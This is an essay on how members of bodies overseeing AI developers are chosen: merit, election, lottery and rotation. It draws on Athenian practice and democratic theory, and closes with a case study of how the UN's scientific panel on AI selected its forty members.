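# Merit, election, lottery and rotation as ways to select people who oversee advanced AI

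## The four methods and the tests for comparing them

Companies, governments and international organisations have set up bodies to oversee the developers of advanced artificial intelligence. An oversight body is a group with the power to inspect, advise on, block or direct what those developers do. There are only a few ways to choose its members. Experts or sitting members can pick people for their ability, voters can elect them, or they can be drawn by lottery. A rule can also require members to leave after a fixed time. Political thinkers have debated these methods since classical Athens, which used several of them at once.

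Merit selection means choosing people by judged ability, through examination, open application or expert review. A civil service, for example, may hire the highest scorers on a written test. Co-option, in which sitting members vote in new ones, also counts as merit selection, since the fellows of a learned society are supposed to judge a candidate's work when they elect a new fellow. It is a looser form because the members don't have to announce a standard in advance, as examiners do, so outsiders may not know what to prepare for. Election leaves the choice to voters, as when a town picks its mayor. Sortition means choosing office-holders by lottery, the way trial jurors are chosen. Rotation is a rule that makes people leave a post after a fixed time so that others take it, such as the two-term limit on American presidents.

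Rotation governs how a person leaves a post, so it can be combined with merit selection, election or lottery, which govern how a person enters one. The rules for leaving can matter as much as the rules for entering. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the most capable AI systems, proposes an independent body to judge whether developers have given real answers about who can stop a system. Its named members would come from fields such as AI safety research, law and institutional investment. They would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them. The paper's test of independence is who can remove a member and who pays. This arrangement shields members from everyone outside the body, not only the companies. A fixed term produces rotation only if the member cannot simply be reappointed.

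### Kinds of oversight body and their powers

Inside an AI company, a board of directors supervises senior management. Without one, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), executives can chase short-term performance and ignore risks. A company may add a separate body with a similar function, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside the company, state regulators enforce the law, and scientific panels such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on risk. A citizens' assembly, drawn by lottery to mirror a population, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a developer, with access to its systems and staff, to test its models and safeguards.

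These bodies differ a good deal in what they can make a developer do, and the power to advise is the weakest. In the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people chosen by lottery produced 149 proposals over seven sessions. The president had promised to pass their work on "without a filter". Ter-Minassian (2025) recounts in *Democratizing AI Governance* that the government then drew on the proposals for a 2021 law but weakened several of the main ones. It was free to do so because the citizens could only make recommendations.

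A body with power to block can stop something, such as the release of a model, while one with power to direct can tell the company what to do instead. OpenAI's safety framework gives its board both powers, so the board may reverse a decision by management or order a different course. That is unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, found board-level oversight of risk at only three of them. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. At most of the companies, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

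The choice of method matters more as overseers gain power. If they can halt a release, a company has a much stronger reason to care who they are, and perhaps to influence their selection, than if they only give advice it can ignore. Capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests of those it oversees, can begin with the appointment. The public also has more at stake in knowing how the members were chosen and how they could be removed.

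### Open access, competence and accountability

Three tests help compare the methods. Open access is the extent to which people outside the existing circle have a real chance of getting a post. Competence is the ability to make good decisions on the questions the body faces, which may require knowledge of machine learning or law, or judgement about which risks a society should accept. Competence alone may not give someone the right to decide; the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "knows best" to "should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. Accountability means that office-holders must answer for their decisions to someone who can sanction or remove them.

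The tests conflict with one another. Suppose a government wants nine people to decide whether a company may release a new model. A lottery among all adults gives everybody the same chance on paper, but many people decline to serve, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that organisers of real assemblies draw from those who agree. Refusals can also lower competence. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that if people with more expertise are less willing to give up the time, the group that serves may know less on average than the population it came from. With so few members, though, chance could also produce an unusually able group.

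The government could instead hire the nine people with the best record in testing AI systems. If most of them learned to do this at the AI companies, access narrows to industry insiders, and the public must trust people who may hope to return to those companies. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a related problem in which developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, while regulators can demand an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one. Election would let voters remove the nine, but it would also tempt members to pander, which means choosing what voters currently favour despite having reason to think it wrong.

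John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished two meanings of open access. Where careers are merely "open to talents", everyone has the same legal right to try for a post, which still allows a great deal of exclusion. Even a communist state could meet this formal standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, by admitting the best-qualified people to the ruling party through a competitive examination. Rawls also wanted people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever their class of origin. Without this fair chance, he thought, those excluded from posts could justly complain even if they benefited from the work of those who held them, because they would miss the self-realisation that comes from performing social duties with skill. Paul Gomberg (2010), in *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity*,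 criticises the wording of this principle because class also shapes willingness to try, so children of poorer families can end up with worse chances without any breach of it. Rawls was writing about whole societies, but the distinction also applies to a single committee. An AI panel that advertises for applicants worldwide is formally open, but a capable engineer with no contacts in the field may still have very little chance of getting onto it.

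### Lot and rotation in Athens

Athens used lotteries for about two centuries and deliberately combined them with other methods. The Athenians filled about 600 of roughly 700 magistracies by lot, according to Bernard Manin's *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). A magistrate chosen this way served for one year and could never hold the same post again. Much of the work was routine. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, lists men who checked the purity of goods in the market, tested weights and measures, repaired temples and maintained the roads. The citizen who presided over the Council's standing committee kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the treasure. He served for one night and one day and could not serve again.

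Athens also used lotteries to fill powerful political bodies. Candidates from each district were chosen by lot for the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business and supervised the administration. Nobody could serve on it more than twice in his life, and Manin reports a calculation that half of the citizens aged thirty or over must have served at least once. The popular courts had even more power and could overturn decrees the Assembly had already passed. Their judges were amateurs drawn by lot from a yearly pool of 6,000 volunteers, and they sat in panels of 501 or more.

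The Athenians elected their generals and chief financial officers because they wanted proven ability in those posts. According to Aristotle, they also elected the master-builders of their warships. Generals could be re-elected without limit, and Pericles held the post for more than twenty years and Phocion for forty-five. Election gave generals no immunity, and by Manin's account about one in five faced a formal denunciation at some point in his career, sometimes only for losing a battle.

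Athens examined each man chosen by lot before he took office, but the examination covered his legal standing, taxes, military service and conduct towards his parents, not his skill. To explain how the city protected itself against incompetents, Manin puts more weight on the fact that only volunteers entered the draw. A volunteer knew that any citizen could bring a charge against him during his year in office, that the Assembly voted regularly on whether magistrates should continue, and that auditors would check his accounts at the end. If a jury convicted him of embezzlement, he had to repay ten times the sum.

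Montesquieu had already offered much the same explanation in *Spirit of Laws* (1748). He thought lot was natural to democracy but "in itself defective", and that wholly unqualified people must have been reluctant to volunteer. This is an inference from the incentives, and the same penalties may also have deterred some able but cautious men. It seems clear that accountability came from the audits, charges and votes that the Athenians had to add, since a lottery itself gives voters no way to refuse someone another term.

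These practices reflected the democrats' view, reported in Aristotle's *Politics*, that one part of being free is to rule and be ruled in turn. That view leads to short terms, little or no repetition of office, and the use of lot for every post except those that require experience and skill. Manin points out that a man who gave orders one year and would take them the next knew what obeying felt like and had good reason to be careful with his orders.

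Lottery suits rotation well, because if most people will hold office sooner or later, chance may as well decide the order. Election suits it badly, because voters can keep re-electing the same person, and a term limit works only by overruling them. DemocracyNext, an organisation that wants citizens' assemblies to shape the governance of AI, likewise argues that sortition (selection by lottery) allows decision-making responsibility to rotate.

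Athens in the fourth century BC, however, had about 20,000 citizens old enough to hold office and needed several hundred new office-holders every year. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were excluded. A modern country has millions of adults and may have a dozen seats on an AI oversight body. Hardly anyone subject to that body's decisions will ever serve on it, so most of the mutual restraint that Manin describes disappears, even if the lottery is fair.

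Aristotle thought a city could combine methods. He praised Tarentum, a Greek city in southern Italy, for filling some offices by vote, so that the administration would be better, and others by lot, so that the people could take part. He added that a city could get a similar result within a single office by electing some of its members and choosing the rest by lot.

### Why elections favour the distinguished

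The Greeks regarded selection by lot as democratic and election as aristocratic, and Montesquieu and Rousseau still agreed with them in the eighteenth century. Manin tries to explain why they were right by examining what choosing a person involves.

Voters do not have to treat candidates even-handedly. A candidate may lose because people dislike his face, whereas someone who sits an examination knows the standard and can work towards it. Voters also need a reason to prefer one candidate, and a quality that many people share is not enough, because a rival will probably have it too. Manin argues that this holds even when voters want somebody like themselves, since they must still choose one of the many people who are. The advantage therefore goes to a candidate with a quality that voters value and few others possess. Candidates who stand out also get more attention, and a locally eminent person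 has in effect been campaigning for years before the campaign begins. Finally, making oneself known costs money, which helps the rich and those whom the rich are willing to fund.

Elections favour candidates whom voters perceive as superior, whether or not they are. If voters take eloquence for a sign of good judgement, they will elect eloquent people whose judgement may be poor. One benefit of repeated elections is that voters can learn from this mistake and judge candidates differently next time.

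Manin used deduction rather than statistics because any link between winning elections and social rank might only reflect the unequal societies in which elections take place. His argument therefore gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could well differ between a presidential race and a contest for an obscure regulatory post. He allows that public funding and spending limits could in principle remove the advantage of money, but the other advantages come from the act of choosing itself.

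He also insists that election gives every vote the same weight and lets voters together dismiss an office-holder when the term ends. Election therefore does better on accountability than on open access, because all citizens can help remove an office-holder but few have much chance of replacing one.

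## Whether expertise gives a right to decide

Merit selection may put competent people on an oversight body, but competence alone does not explain why others should accept their decisions. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in relation to governments. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and better-educated people to have more than one. Both proposals are forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more.

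*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) sets out the argument for epistocracy in three steps. First, some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how people vote. Second, some people know better than others which decisions those are. Third, those people should have authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two. A law can be unjust even if a majority voted for it, and almost everyone believes that some people have much worse political judgement than others.

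Estlund rejects the third step as an instance of the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. A state may be able to jail people who don't pay a tax, but unless it has authority, its demand gives them no duty to pay. Knowing what the tax ought to be does not give anyone that power.

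Supporters of epistocracy have compared politics to medicine since ancient times, because nobody would settle a medical emergency by a vote. Estlund agrees that patients should listen to doctors. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. The comparison therefore does not show that expertise gives someone a right to govern.

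Estlund considered the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because they know best in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He first applied the same reasoning to Catholics. If being right gave people a right to rule, Catholics would have that right if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, they would not have to convince anyone else. Estlund finds this implausible, and he thinks the argument is no better for economists.

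He also says there that the argument lacks a premise connecting expertise to authority. An epistocrat could add one, for instance that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, therefore wonders whether the mistake is a fallacy or just a false belief about what gives people authority. This question matters less than whether any such premise is true.

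### Authority that all qualified people could accept

Estlund defends a different premise, that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. This requires neither actual consent nor a justification that everybody would accept. Someone who thinks his own race has a right to rule the others holds a disqualified view, so his objections don't count. But a mistaken view can still be qualified, so an atheist's objection to rule by the pope counts even if the pope knows God's will.

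Estlund (2009) explained in a reply to critics that he wanted a blander word than "reasonable", which Rawls used in a similar principle, because the ordinary idea of a reasonable person could mislead. He rules out crazy and vicious views but doesn't say exactly which others qualify.

One might object that only true views should be able to defeat a justification. Estlund answers that there is also a truth about what justification requires, and it may require satisfying some people who are wrong. His answer is coherent, but it doesn't prove that the requirement is correct. He largely takes the requirement as a starting point and supports it with cases such as the pope and the atheist.

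If the requirement is correct, unequal power cannot be justified by what Estlund calls invidious comparisons, which are claims that some citizens are politically wiser than others. This is because some qualified people will doubt that the supposed experts are experts, whoever they are. Even if the experts are better judges, that would not give them a right to rule.

### The suspicion of hidden bias

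In his earlier essay *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund tested this position against Mill's plan, which he considers the hardest case. Aristotle had pointed out that the wisest person would probably decide better with the next wisest than alone, so a larger group can decide better than a smaller, more select one. Mill's plan keeps that benefit because nearly everyone votes, but it gives educated people's votes more weight. It also relies on education, which is easier to check than wisdom. Estlund concedes that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal.

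Estlund denies that this settles whether educated people should have more votes, because education may go together with traits that make political judgement worse. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, even after receiving it, their racism could cancel out what they had learned. He calls this the demographic objection, and it applies even if the educated sincerely want what is best for everyone.

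A defender of Mill could correct the group by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender, and could correct for religion too if someone raised it. But some traits are hard to measure, such as a hidden tendency towards sexism, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks a person could reasonably suspect that some such trait remains, given how past societies treated the people they excluded from power. A suspicion that a qualified person could hold is enough, even if it is false, because a justification must be acceptable to all qualified people.

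Estlund applies the same reasoning to an idea that democrats may find attractive, that victims of injustice understand justice better than other people. His objection is that the injury might also have damaged their judgement. By this standard, a government that reserved seats on an AI oversight body for people harmed by AI could not justify their power by claiming that they had superior insight. It would need another reason, such as fairness to them.

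### Why democracy only has to beat chance

Many philosophers defend democracy as a fair procedure, whatever the quality of its decisions. Estlund thinks fairness is not enough. If it were, a government could choose between two proposals by flipping a coin, which would cost less than a vote and treat everyone equally, since no one could change the result. Hardly anyone would accept this, so he infers that people want a procedure with some tendency to find good answers.

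Estlund's example does not count directly against sortition, because the coin chooses a policy, while a lottery for office chooses people who can then study the evidence and argue about it. The example does suggest that a fair draw would not be enough to give an assembly authority if its members decided carelessly.

Estlund uses the jury trial as his model. A jailer who believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent still has a duty, within limits, not to release him. The verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that uses evidence, cross-examination and deliberation and tends to reach the right answer. If courts decided cases at random, it would be hard to see why the jailer should pay attention to their verdicts.

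Estlund argues that the same is true of laws. A citizen may be obliged to pay a somewhat unjust tax if a properly working democracy debated and passed it. The procedure has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view could accept. An epistocracy might be more accurate still, but not all qualified points of view could accept it.

This explains which procedure should have authority but not how it binds people who never agreed to it. Estlund answers that refusing consent is sometimes wrong, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release anyone from authority. In his example, a woman owes a friend help cleaning out his garage because he has helped her a lot. If it would be wrong for her to refuse to work under his direction, she has a duty to follow it even if she refuses. He thinks people would likewise be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent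 democracy, because everyone has a duty to support a system that makes just laws.

Estlund's case for democracy rests on the modest hope that people who think together and aim at justice will have some success, not on a claim that democracies are highly accurate. He declines to rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It shows that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority vote is almost certain to be right. With 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and with 10,000 voters, about 98%. But political choices often involve more than two options, and voters who share a prejudice can do worse than chance.

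### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, thinks this bar is too low. He defends a competence principle, which says it is unjust to take away citizens' life, liberty or property, or significantly change their prospects, by force if the decision is made incompetently or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Enforcing these verdicts would be wrong even if the defendants happened to be guilty, and even if the same juries had handled all their other cases well.

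Governments also impose serious decisions by force, so Brennan applies the principle to officials and then to voters. He says this does not commit the expert/boss fallacy, because an epistocrat only has to claim that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. One way to exclude incompetent people would be to require voters to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

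For the sake of argument, Brennan accepts that such an examination would be unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about what it should test, but he thinks universal suffrage is worse. Voting ages also draw a debatable line between competent and incompetent people, and they exclude some seventeen-year-olds who would vote well, but few people regard this as a terrible injustice. Brennan considers a good examination about as unjust as a voting age, and universal suffrage about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

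The comparison with voting ages is imperfect, since almost all children grow up and get the vote, while some adults might fail the examination every time. Brennan guesses that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. He admits that a ruling party could use the examination to exclude its opponents and that nobody knows how well such a system would work, so he suggests trying it in one American state first.

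Brennan's principle is easier to apply to a small oversight body than to an electorate, because governments already require qualifications for many posts. He observes that not just anybody can run the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The principle gives a reason to require a minimum level of competence and careful decision-making from members of an AI oversight body, whether they are appointed, elected or drawn by lot. It doesn't show that the most expert candidate should get the seat, or how much power the seat should carry.

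### Whether the same standard defeats democracy

Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that Estlund's objection to epistocracy would also rule out every other plausible form of government. Under what he calls the viability constraint, an objection with this result cannot be sound, since only an anarchist could accept an argument that leaves no legitimate government.

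Mulligan then builds a demographic objection to democracy. He grants for the sake of argument that large groups of voters have the advantage that Condorcet described. If each voter is right 52% of the time, the majority in a group of more than 2,633 will be right more often than a single ruler who is right 98% of the time. But he argues that a reasonable person could believe voters share biases that cancel this advantage. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealings with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies showing that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. This is more evidence of bias among voters than Estlund demands for the suspicion that educated people have some unknown flaw.

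Estlund anticipated this kind of challenge. Majorities rule over minorities in a democracy too, but unequal voting rights would also place some people formally and permanently under others, and he thinks this added inequality needs its own justification. Without one, he holds, equal suffrage is the default. Mulligan replies that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government. He adds that American federal agencies already make rules backed by criminal law, although voters have only indirect control over the people who write them.

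Mulligan would solve the problem by requiring a reasonable objection to rest on at least some evidence. This seems right, because if conjecture alone were enough, opponents could reject any AI oversight body by supposing that its members share an undiscovered defect. An expert panel whose members hoped to return to AI companies might still face a reasonable objection, because critics could point to a known conflict of interest.

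Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks Estlund's argument does not rule out some kinds of epistocracy, partly because Estlund pictures epistocracy as rule by a tiny elite. The group that knows best collectively might not include the people who know most individually, for instance if less knowledgeable people listen to one another better. The best group could also change with the issue. Judges' votes might count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes in one on schools. Everyone could then belong to the favoured group on some questions, which weakens the complaint that one class permanently rules another. Under such a scheme, security engineers' votes might count for more on how to protect a model from theft but not on whether AI should replace teachers.

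He offers a different reason for denying that expertise always justifies authority. The procedure people use can affect which options they have. Experts might pick the best option from a poor set, while less expert people pick the second-best from a much better set and get a better result. For example, an elected regulator might be able to impose a costly safety rule that companies and the public would obey, while a self-appointed panel of scientists might face so much resistance that it could only issue guidance. The scientists' greater knowledge would not make up for the difference.

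### Whether citizens can recognise the experts

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) rejects epistocracy without using Estlund's requirement of acceptability, which some critics find hard to justify. It first separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that people have a duty to obey someone because she is an expert. The other is that an expert should hold an office whose authority comes from something else, such as the need for a single body to coordinate everyone.

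He thinks the best argument for the duty to obey is that an expert's orders make up for other people's poor judgement. The orders can do this only if people are better at identifying the expert than at judging the matter themselves, which they often are. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a shoemaker's shoes fit, and two patients who disagree about medicine can both see which doctor cures more people.

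Moral expertise is harder to identify because there is no separate test of success. People must use their own moral judgement to check whether someone has judged moral questions well, so people with different moral views will choose different experts. Political authority must bind most people to the same decision-maker, so it cannot rest on moral expertise in a society with deep moral disagreement. General qualities such as impartiality do not help much, because too many people have them to single out one ruler.

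Viehoff considers whether people could obey whoever holds a title that happens to go with expertise, even if they did not know why obeying was useful, as small children obey their parents. In politics, such a title would bring money and respect, so people without expertise would try to get it. As the link between the title and expertise weakened, the rulers would have little incentive to restore it, and the public would not know that anything had gone wrong.

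Viehoff is much more favourable to putting experts in offices that already have authority. Suppose two people could fill a post, everyone would obey either of them, and one is a better judge. The public is better off with the better judge even if most people cannot tell which one she is, though whoever makes the appointment must be able to tell. Experts have no right to the post, and Viehoff warns against fixing detailed qualifications for decades ahead, because the qualities that matter can change as the problems do. This warning clearly applies to AI, where a rule based on the skills needed to test today's models could exclude the people best able to deal with later ones.

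Viehoff's argument depends on how much people actually disagree about morality, so it would be weaker in a society whose members largely agreed. Its advantage is that it applies to actual people, whatever counts as a qualified point of view. He also suggests that if an office gets its authority from an equal procedure such as an election, preserving that equality may generally matter more than making the office-holder more reliable, but he leaves the defence of this stronger claim for another occasion.

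### Elections as a form of epistocracy

Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, think Estlund and Brennan have accepted a false choice. Representative democracy already lets a few people rule the rest between elections. They argue that when its institutions work well, those few will be especially competent, and that elections can bring this about without people first agreeing on who the wisest citizens are.

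The first explanation is that holding office gives a person reasons to decide carefully. One vote among millions is very unlikely to change a policy, so a citizen has little reason to study it. A legislator's vote is much more likely to matter. Legislators also want to keep their jobs, so they have a reason to care how their decisions affect voters. Almost any reasonably able person would decide more carefully under these conditions, so the argument does not depend on legislators having been wiser than other citizens before they took office.

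Landa and Pevnick's second explanation is that voters can select better people over time. If educated politicians turn out to share a harmful bias, voters who see the bad results can replace them. Disagreement about who is competent and worry about hidden bias become less serious when the public can keep revising its choice. Landa and Pevnick admit that many existing democracies don't work like this, and they offer the two explanations as a guide to designing institutions. Campaign money or poor information can prevent either effect.

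On this account, a small body drawn by lot would give each member real influence, and so a reason to study the question, but voters could not remove them. Rotation does not solve the problem of epistocracy either. Landa and Pevnick imagine a country that gives everyone an intelligence test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. The rulers would change, but people could still object to the standard and to the biases of those who met it. Landa and Pevnick also oppose term limits for elected officials, because these remove people whom voters have found to be good at the job.

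Landa and Pevnick's argument works best when voters can see the results of a policy before the next election. Voters may not know how to fix an economy, but they can tell when it is doing badly. The results of AI oversight may be much harder to see. A regulator could approve a dangerous system and be lucky for years, or prevent a disaster that no one hears about. Landa and Pevnick say that officials are more tempted to pander when results take a long time to appear. Elections may therefore be worse at producing competent AI overseers than competent managers of more familiar problems.

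### Measuring, advising and deciding on AI risk

How these arguments apply depends on the job an AI expert does. A technical question is about what is true or what would happen, such as how often a model helps a tester break into a computer network. A value question is about what people should want or accept, such as how much risk of a serious cyberattack they should accept in return for faster medical research. Someone can be very good at answering technical questions but no better than anyone else at answering value questions.

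A company or government that hires an expert to measure a risk does not commit the expert/boss fallacy, because she reports a result and nobody has to obey her. Estlund's ban on invidious comparisons concerns wisdom about what politics ought to aim at. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that the ban, as Estlund states it, doesn't cover other kinds of knowledge. People can also check technical skill more easily than moral skill, for example by comparing an evaluator's predictions with what a model later does. Viehoff cautions that determined opponents can undermine public recognition even of scientific experts, and he suspects that climate change denial works partly this way.

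Measuring a model's risks involves some value judgements. An evaluator with limited time has to decide which harms to test for, and how much uncertainty to tolerate before calling a model safe. If she reports only a pass or a fail, she has partly decided which risks are acceptable. She can reduce this problem by reporting the measured risk, the uncertainty and the tests she left out, so that someone else can set the threshold for acceptable risk.

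An expert panel that an elected body has authorised can give binding orders. Viehoff gives the example of a government's chief scientist during an epidemic. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease, and following her instructions is the best way to do so, she may have authority over them. She uses her knowledge to tell people how to meet an aim that a democratic decision has already set. An AI panel could have the same kind of authority if a legislature set the maximum acceptable risk and asked the panel to stop any model that exceeded it.

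Estlund says he is not sure he would want to reject the greater formal power of legislators, judges and appointed officials. Their power can come from the procedure that created their offices, so it does not have to rest on the claim that they are wiser than other citizens. The legislature may then choose experts for those offices because it expects them to do the work better.

Delegation solves only part of the problem, because legislatures rarely set aims so precisely. A law may tell a panel to prevent "unreasonable" risks from AI, and the panel must then decide which risks are unreasonable. More precise instructions can also go wrong, since something that experts treat as a means may matter to citizens for its own sake. Landa and Pevnick imagine that citizens tell legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life, and the legislators respond by banning both private handguns and abortion.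 Similarly, a panel told to minimise deaths from AI might ban the publication of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some citizens would see that as a loss of scientific freedom they had never agreed to.

Citizens would also find it hard to tell whether the panel had followed its instructions. Landa and Pevnick give the example of officials who narrow the racial gap in wealth and say they could not have narrowed it further. Without considerable expertise, the public can't know whether this is true or whether the officials quietly preferred another goal. An AI panel that approved a risky model could claim that no safer alternative was practical. The elected body can limit the panel's discretion by setting thresholds itself, requiring the panel to publish its reasons, and keeping the power to overrule it or remove its members. But the elected body would then need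 advisers who can judge the panel's technical claims independently.

The fallacy applies most directly to an expert board that decides for everyone which risks are acceptable and claims the right to do so because of its members' knowledge. The members may know more than anyone else about how a model could fail, and may even make the best decision, but it does not follow that other people have to accept the balance they strike between safety, wealth and scientific progress. Viehoff's argument supports the same conclusion, because people with different values would disagree about which experts strike that balance well.

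A company board, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has legal powers over its own company that do not depend on a claim to rule the public. Estlund and Brennan are mainly concerned with commands and force. A company that releases a dangerous model gives nobody orders, but it does expose people to a risk they haven't accepted, which is closer to a doctor operating without asking. The doctor's skill may make the operation safer, but it does not replace the patient's consent. A private board's power to stop its own company's release is therefore easier to defend than its power to approve one, because by approving a release the board decides what risk outsiders will bear.

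## The United Nations scientific panel on AI: open applications, expert review and a vote of governments

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They publish a report every year, and shorter briefs when they see a need. The panel can only advise, not inspect companies or set rules. The UN combined several methods to select its members. Anyone could apply, UN bodies reviewed the applicants, and governments voted on the result.

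### From the resolution to the list of forty

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the panel in August 2025. In the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to issue an open call for applications with published criteria and to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. States adopted these terms without a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

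Governments had disagreed about how much control they should have over the selection. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries, whose bloc he had represented in UN negotiations on AI, wanted governments more involved in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text required Guterres to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but did not specify how much weight they should carry. It also constrained him slightly more than a draft the United Nations (2025) had circulated in June, by adding a limit by affiliation and a requirement to publish the criteria.

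The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid post filled in an online form and sent a CV of up to three pages, in English. The fields of expertise ranged from machine learning and AI safety to agriculture and international law. More than 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied.

As Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise, and the choice of the final 40 then also took account of discipline, geography, gender, levels of development and governments' nominations. Guterres announced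 his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

Guterres called the review independent. The three reviewing bodies were independent of governments and AI companies, but they had an interest of their own because they later supplied staff to the panel's secretariat. Oweke describes UN agencies as rivals for money and for mandates on AI. This is a reason to want a fuller account of the scoring, though it doesn't show that any of the three bodies favoured a candidate.

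### What an open call does for access

The panel had 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so the average chance of selection was about 1.5%, or one in 65. Few applicants can have faced those odds, because no more than two members could share a nationality. If 300 people had applied from one country, their average chance would have been less than 0.7%. If four had applied from another country and one had been selected, it would have been 25%. The UN has given only the total number of applicants, so outsiders cannot work out the odds for, say, an Indian or a Kenyan. The 40 members come from 37 countries, so more than 100 countries had applicants but no member.

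The open call let people apply without an invitation, but an outsider's chances also depended on how the reviewers judged her, and the UN has published much less about the review than about the call. It has released the broad criteria, an overview of the questions on the form, and the names and short biographies of the people selected. It has not released the weight of each criterion, the reviewers' scores or a shortlist. A rejected applicant therefore can't tell whether the reviewers thought her work was weak or had found two stronger people from her country, so she won't know what to improve before the next call.

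The number of people who passed the first stage would be especially useful to know, and the UN could publish it without embarrassing anyone. If 60 candidates had the necessary expertise, the reviewers mostly ranked people by merit and adjusted the result a little for balance. If 600 had it, only one in fifteen got a place, and considerations other than basic competence almost entirely decided which ones.

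The workload also restricts who can serve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in its first three months. Even if members skipped many of these, that is a lot of unpaid work. A professor whose university treats it as part of her job can manage it more easily than a self-employed researcher who loses income. The Assembly encouraged donors to offer travel support to participants from developing countries, but travel support does not replace lost income.

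Governments could screen candidates before they applied. According to a notice on the website of Algeria's University of Jijel, at least seven applications were to come from each regional conference of universities and ten from a national research directorate. A senior ministry official was to validate them before the candidates applied online. The UN accepted applications directly from individuals, so an Algerian could presumably have ignored this procedure, though a lecturer at a state university might have been afraid to. No Algerian got a place. It is unclear how many other governments screened candidates.

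### Limits by nationality and affiliation

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the two countries' share of seats is far smaller than their share of the industry. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that the limits might exclude world-class talent.

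The loss is probably smaller than it looks, because the rule applies to members' nationality, not where they work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows eight members with posts at American universities, only two of whom are listed as Americans. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley, listed under Saint Kitts and Nevis, teaches in Missouri. The panel therefore has more expertise from American universities than the limit seems to allow, but the list of nationalities overstates the range of places the members know from their current work. Someone who has spent years at an American university may understand her home country well but not know what its regulators can enforce today.

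The limit on members with the same affiliation corrects for some of this. Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, each have two members, the most the rule allows.

Whether such quotas lower competence depends on the questions a body has to answer. This panel has to cover schools, farming, children's rights and languages as well as frontier models. Forty machine-learning researchers might be better at judging a technical benchmark but misjudge how a health chatbot performs in a language with little training data. A panel that only tested models for dangerous abilities would benefit less from a varied membership. Nobody has compared this panel with one chosen without quotas, so it is unknown how much they reduce its expertise, if at all.

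The affiliation rule allows employees of AI developers to serve, but no more than two from any one company. Four of the panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at big technology companies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies, and Oweke doubts that it can be with these four members.

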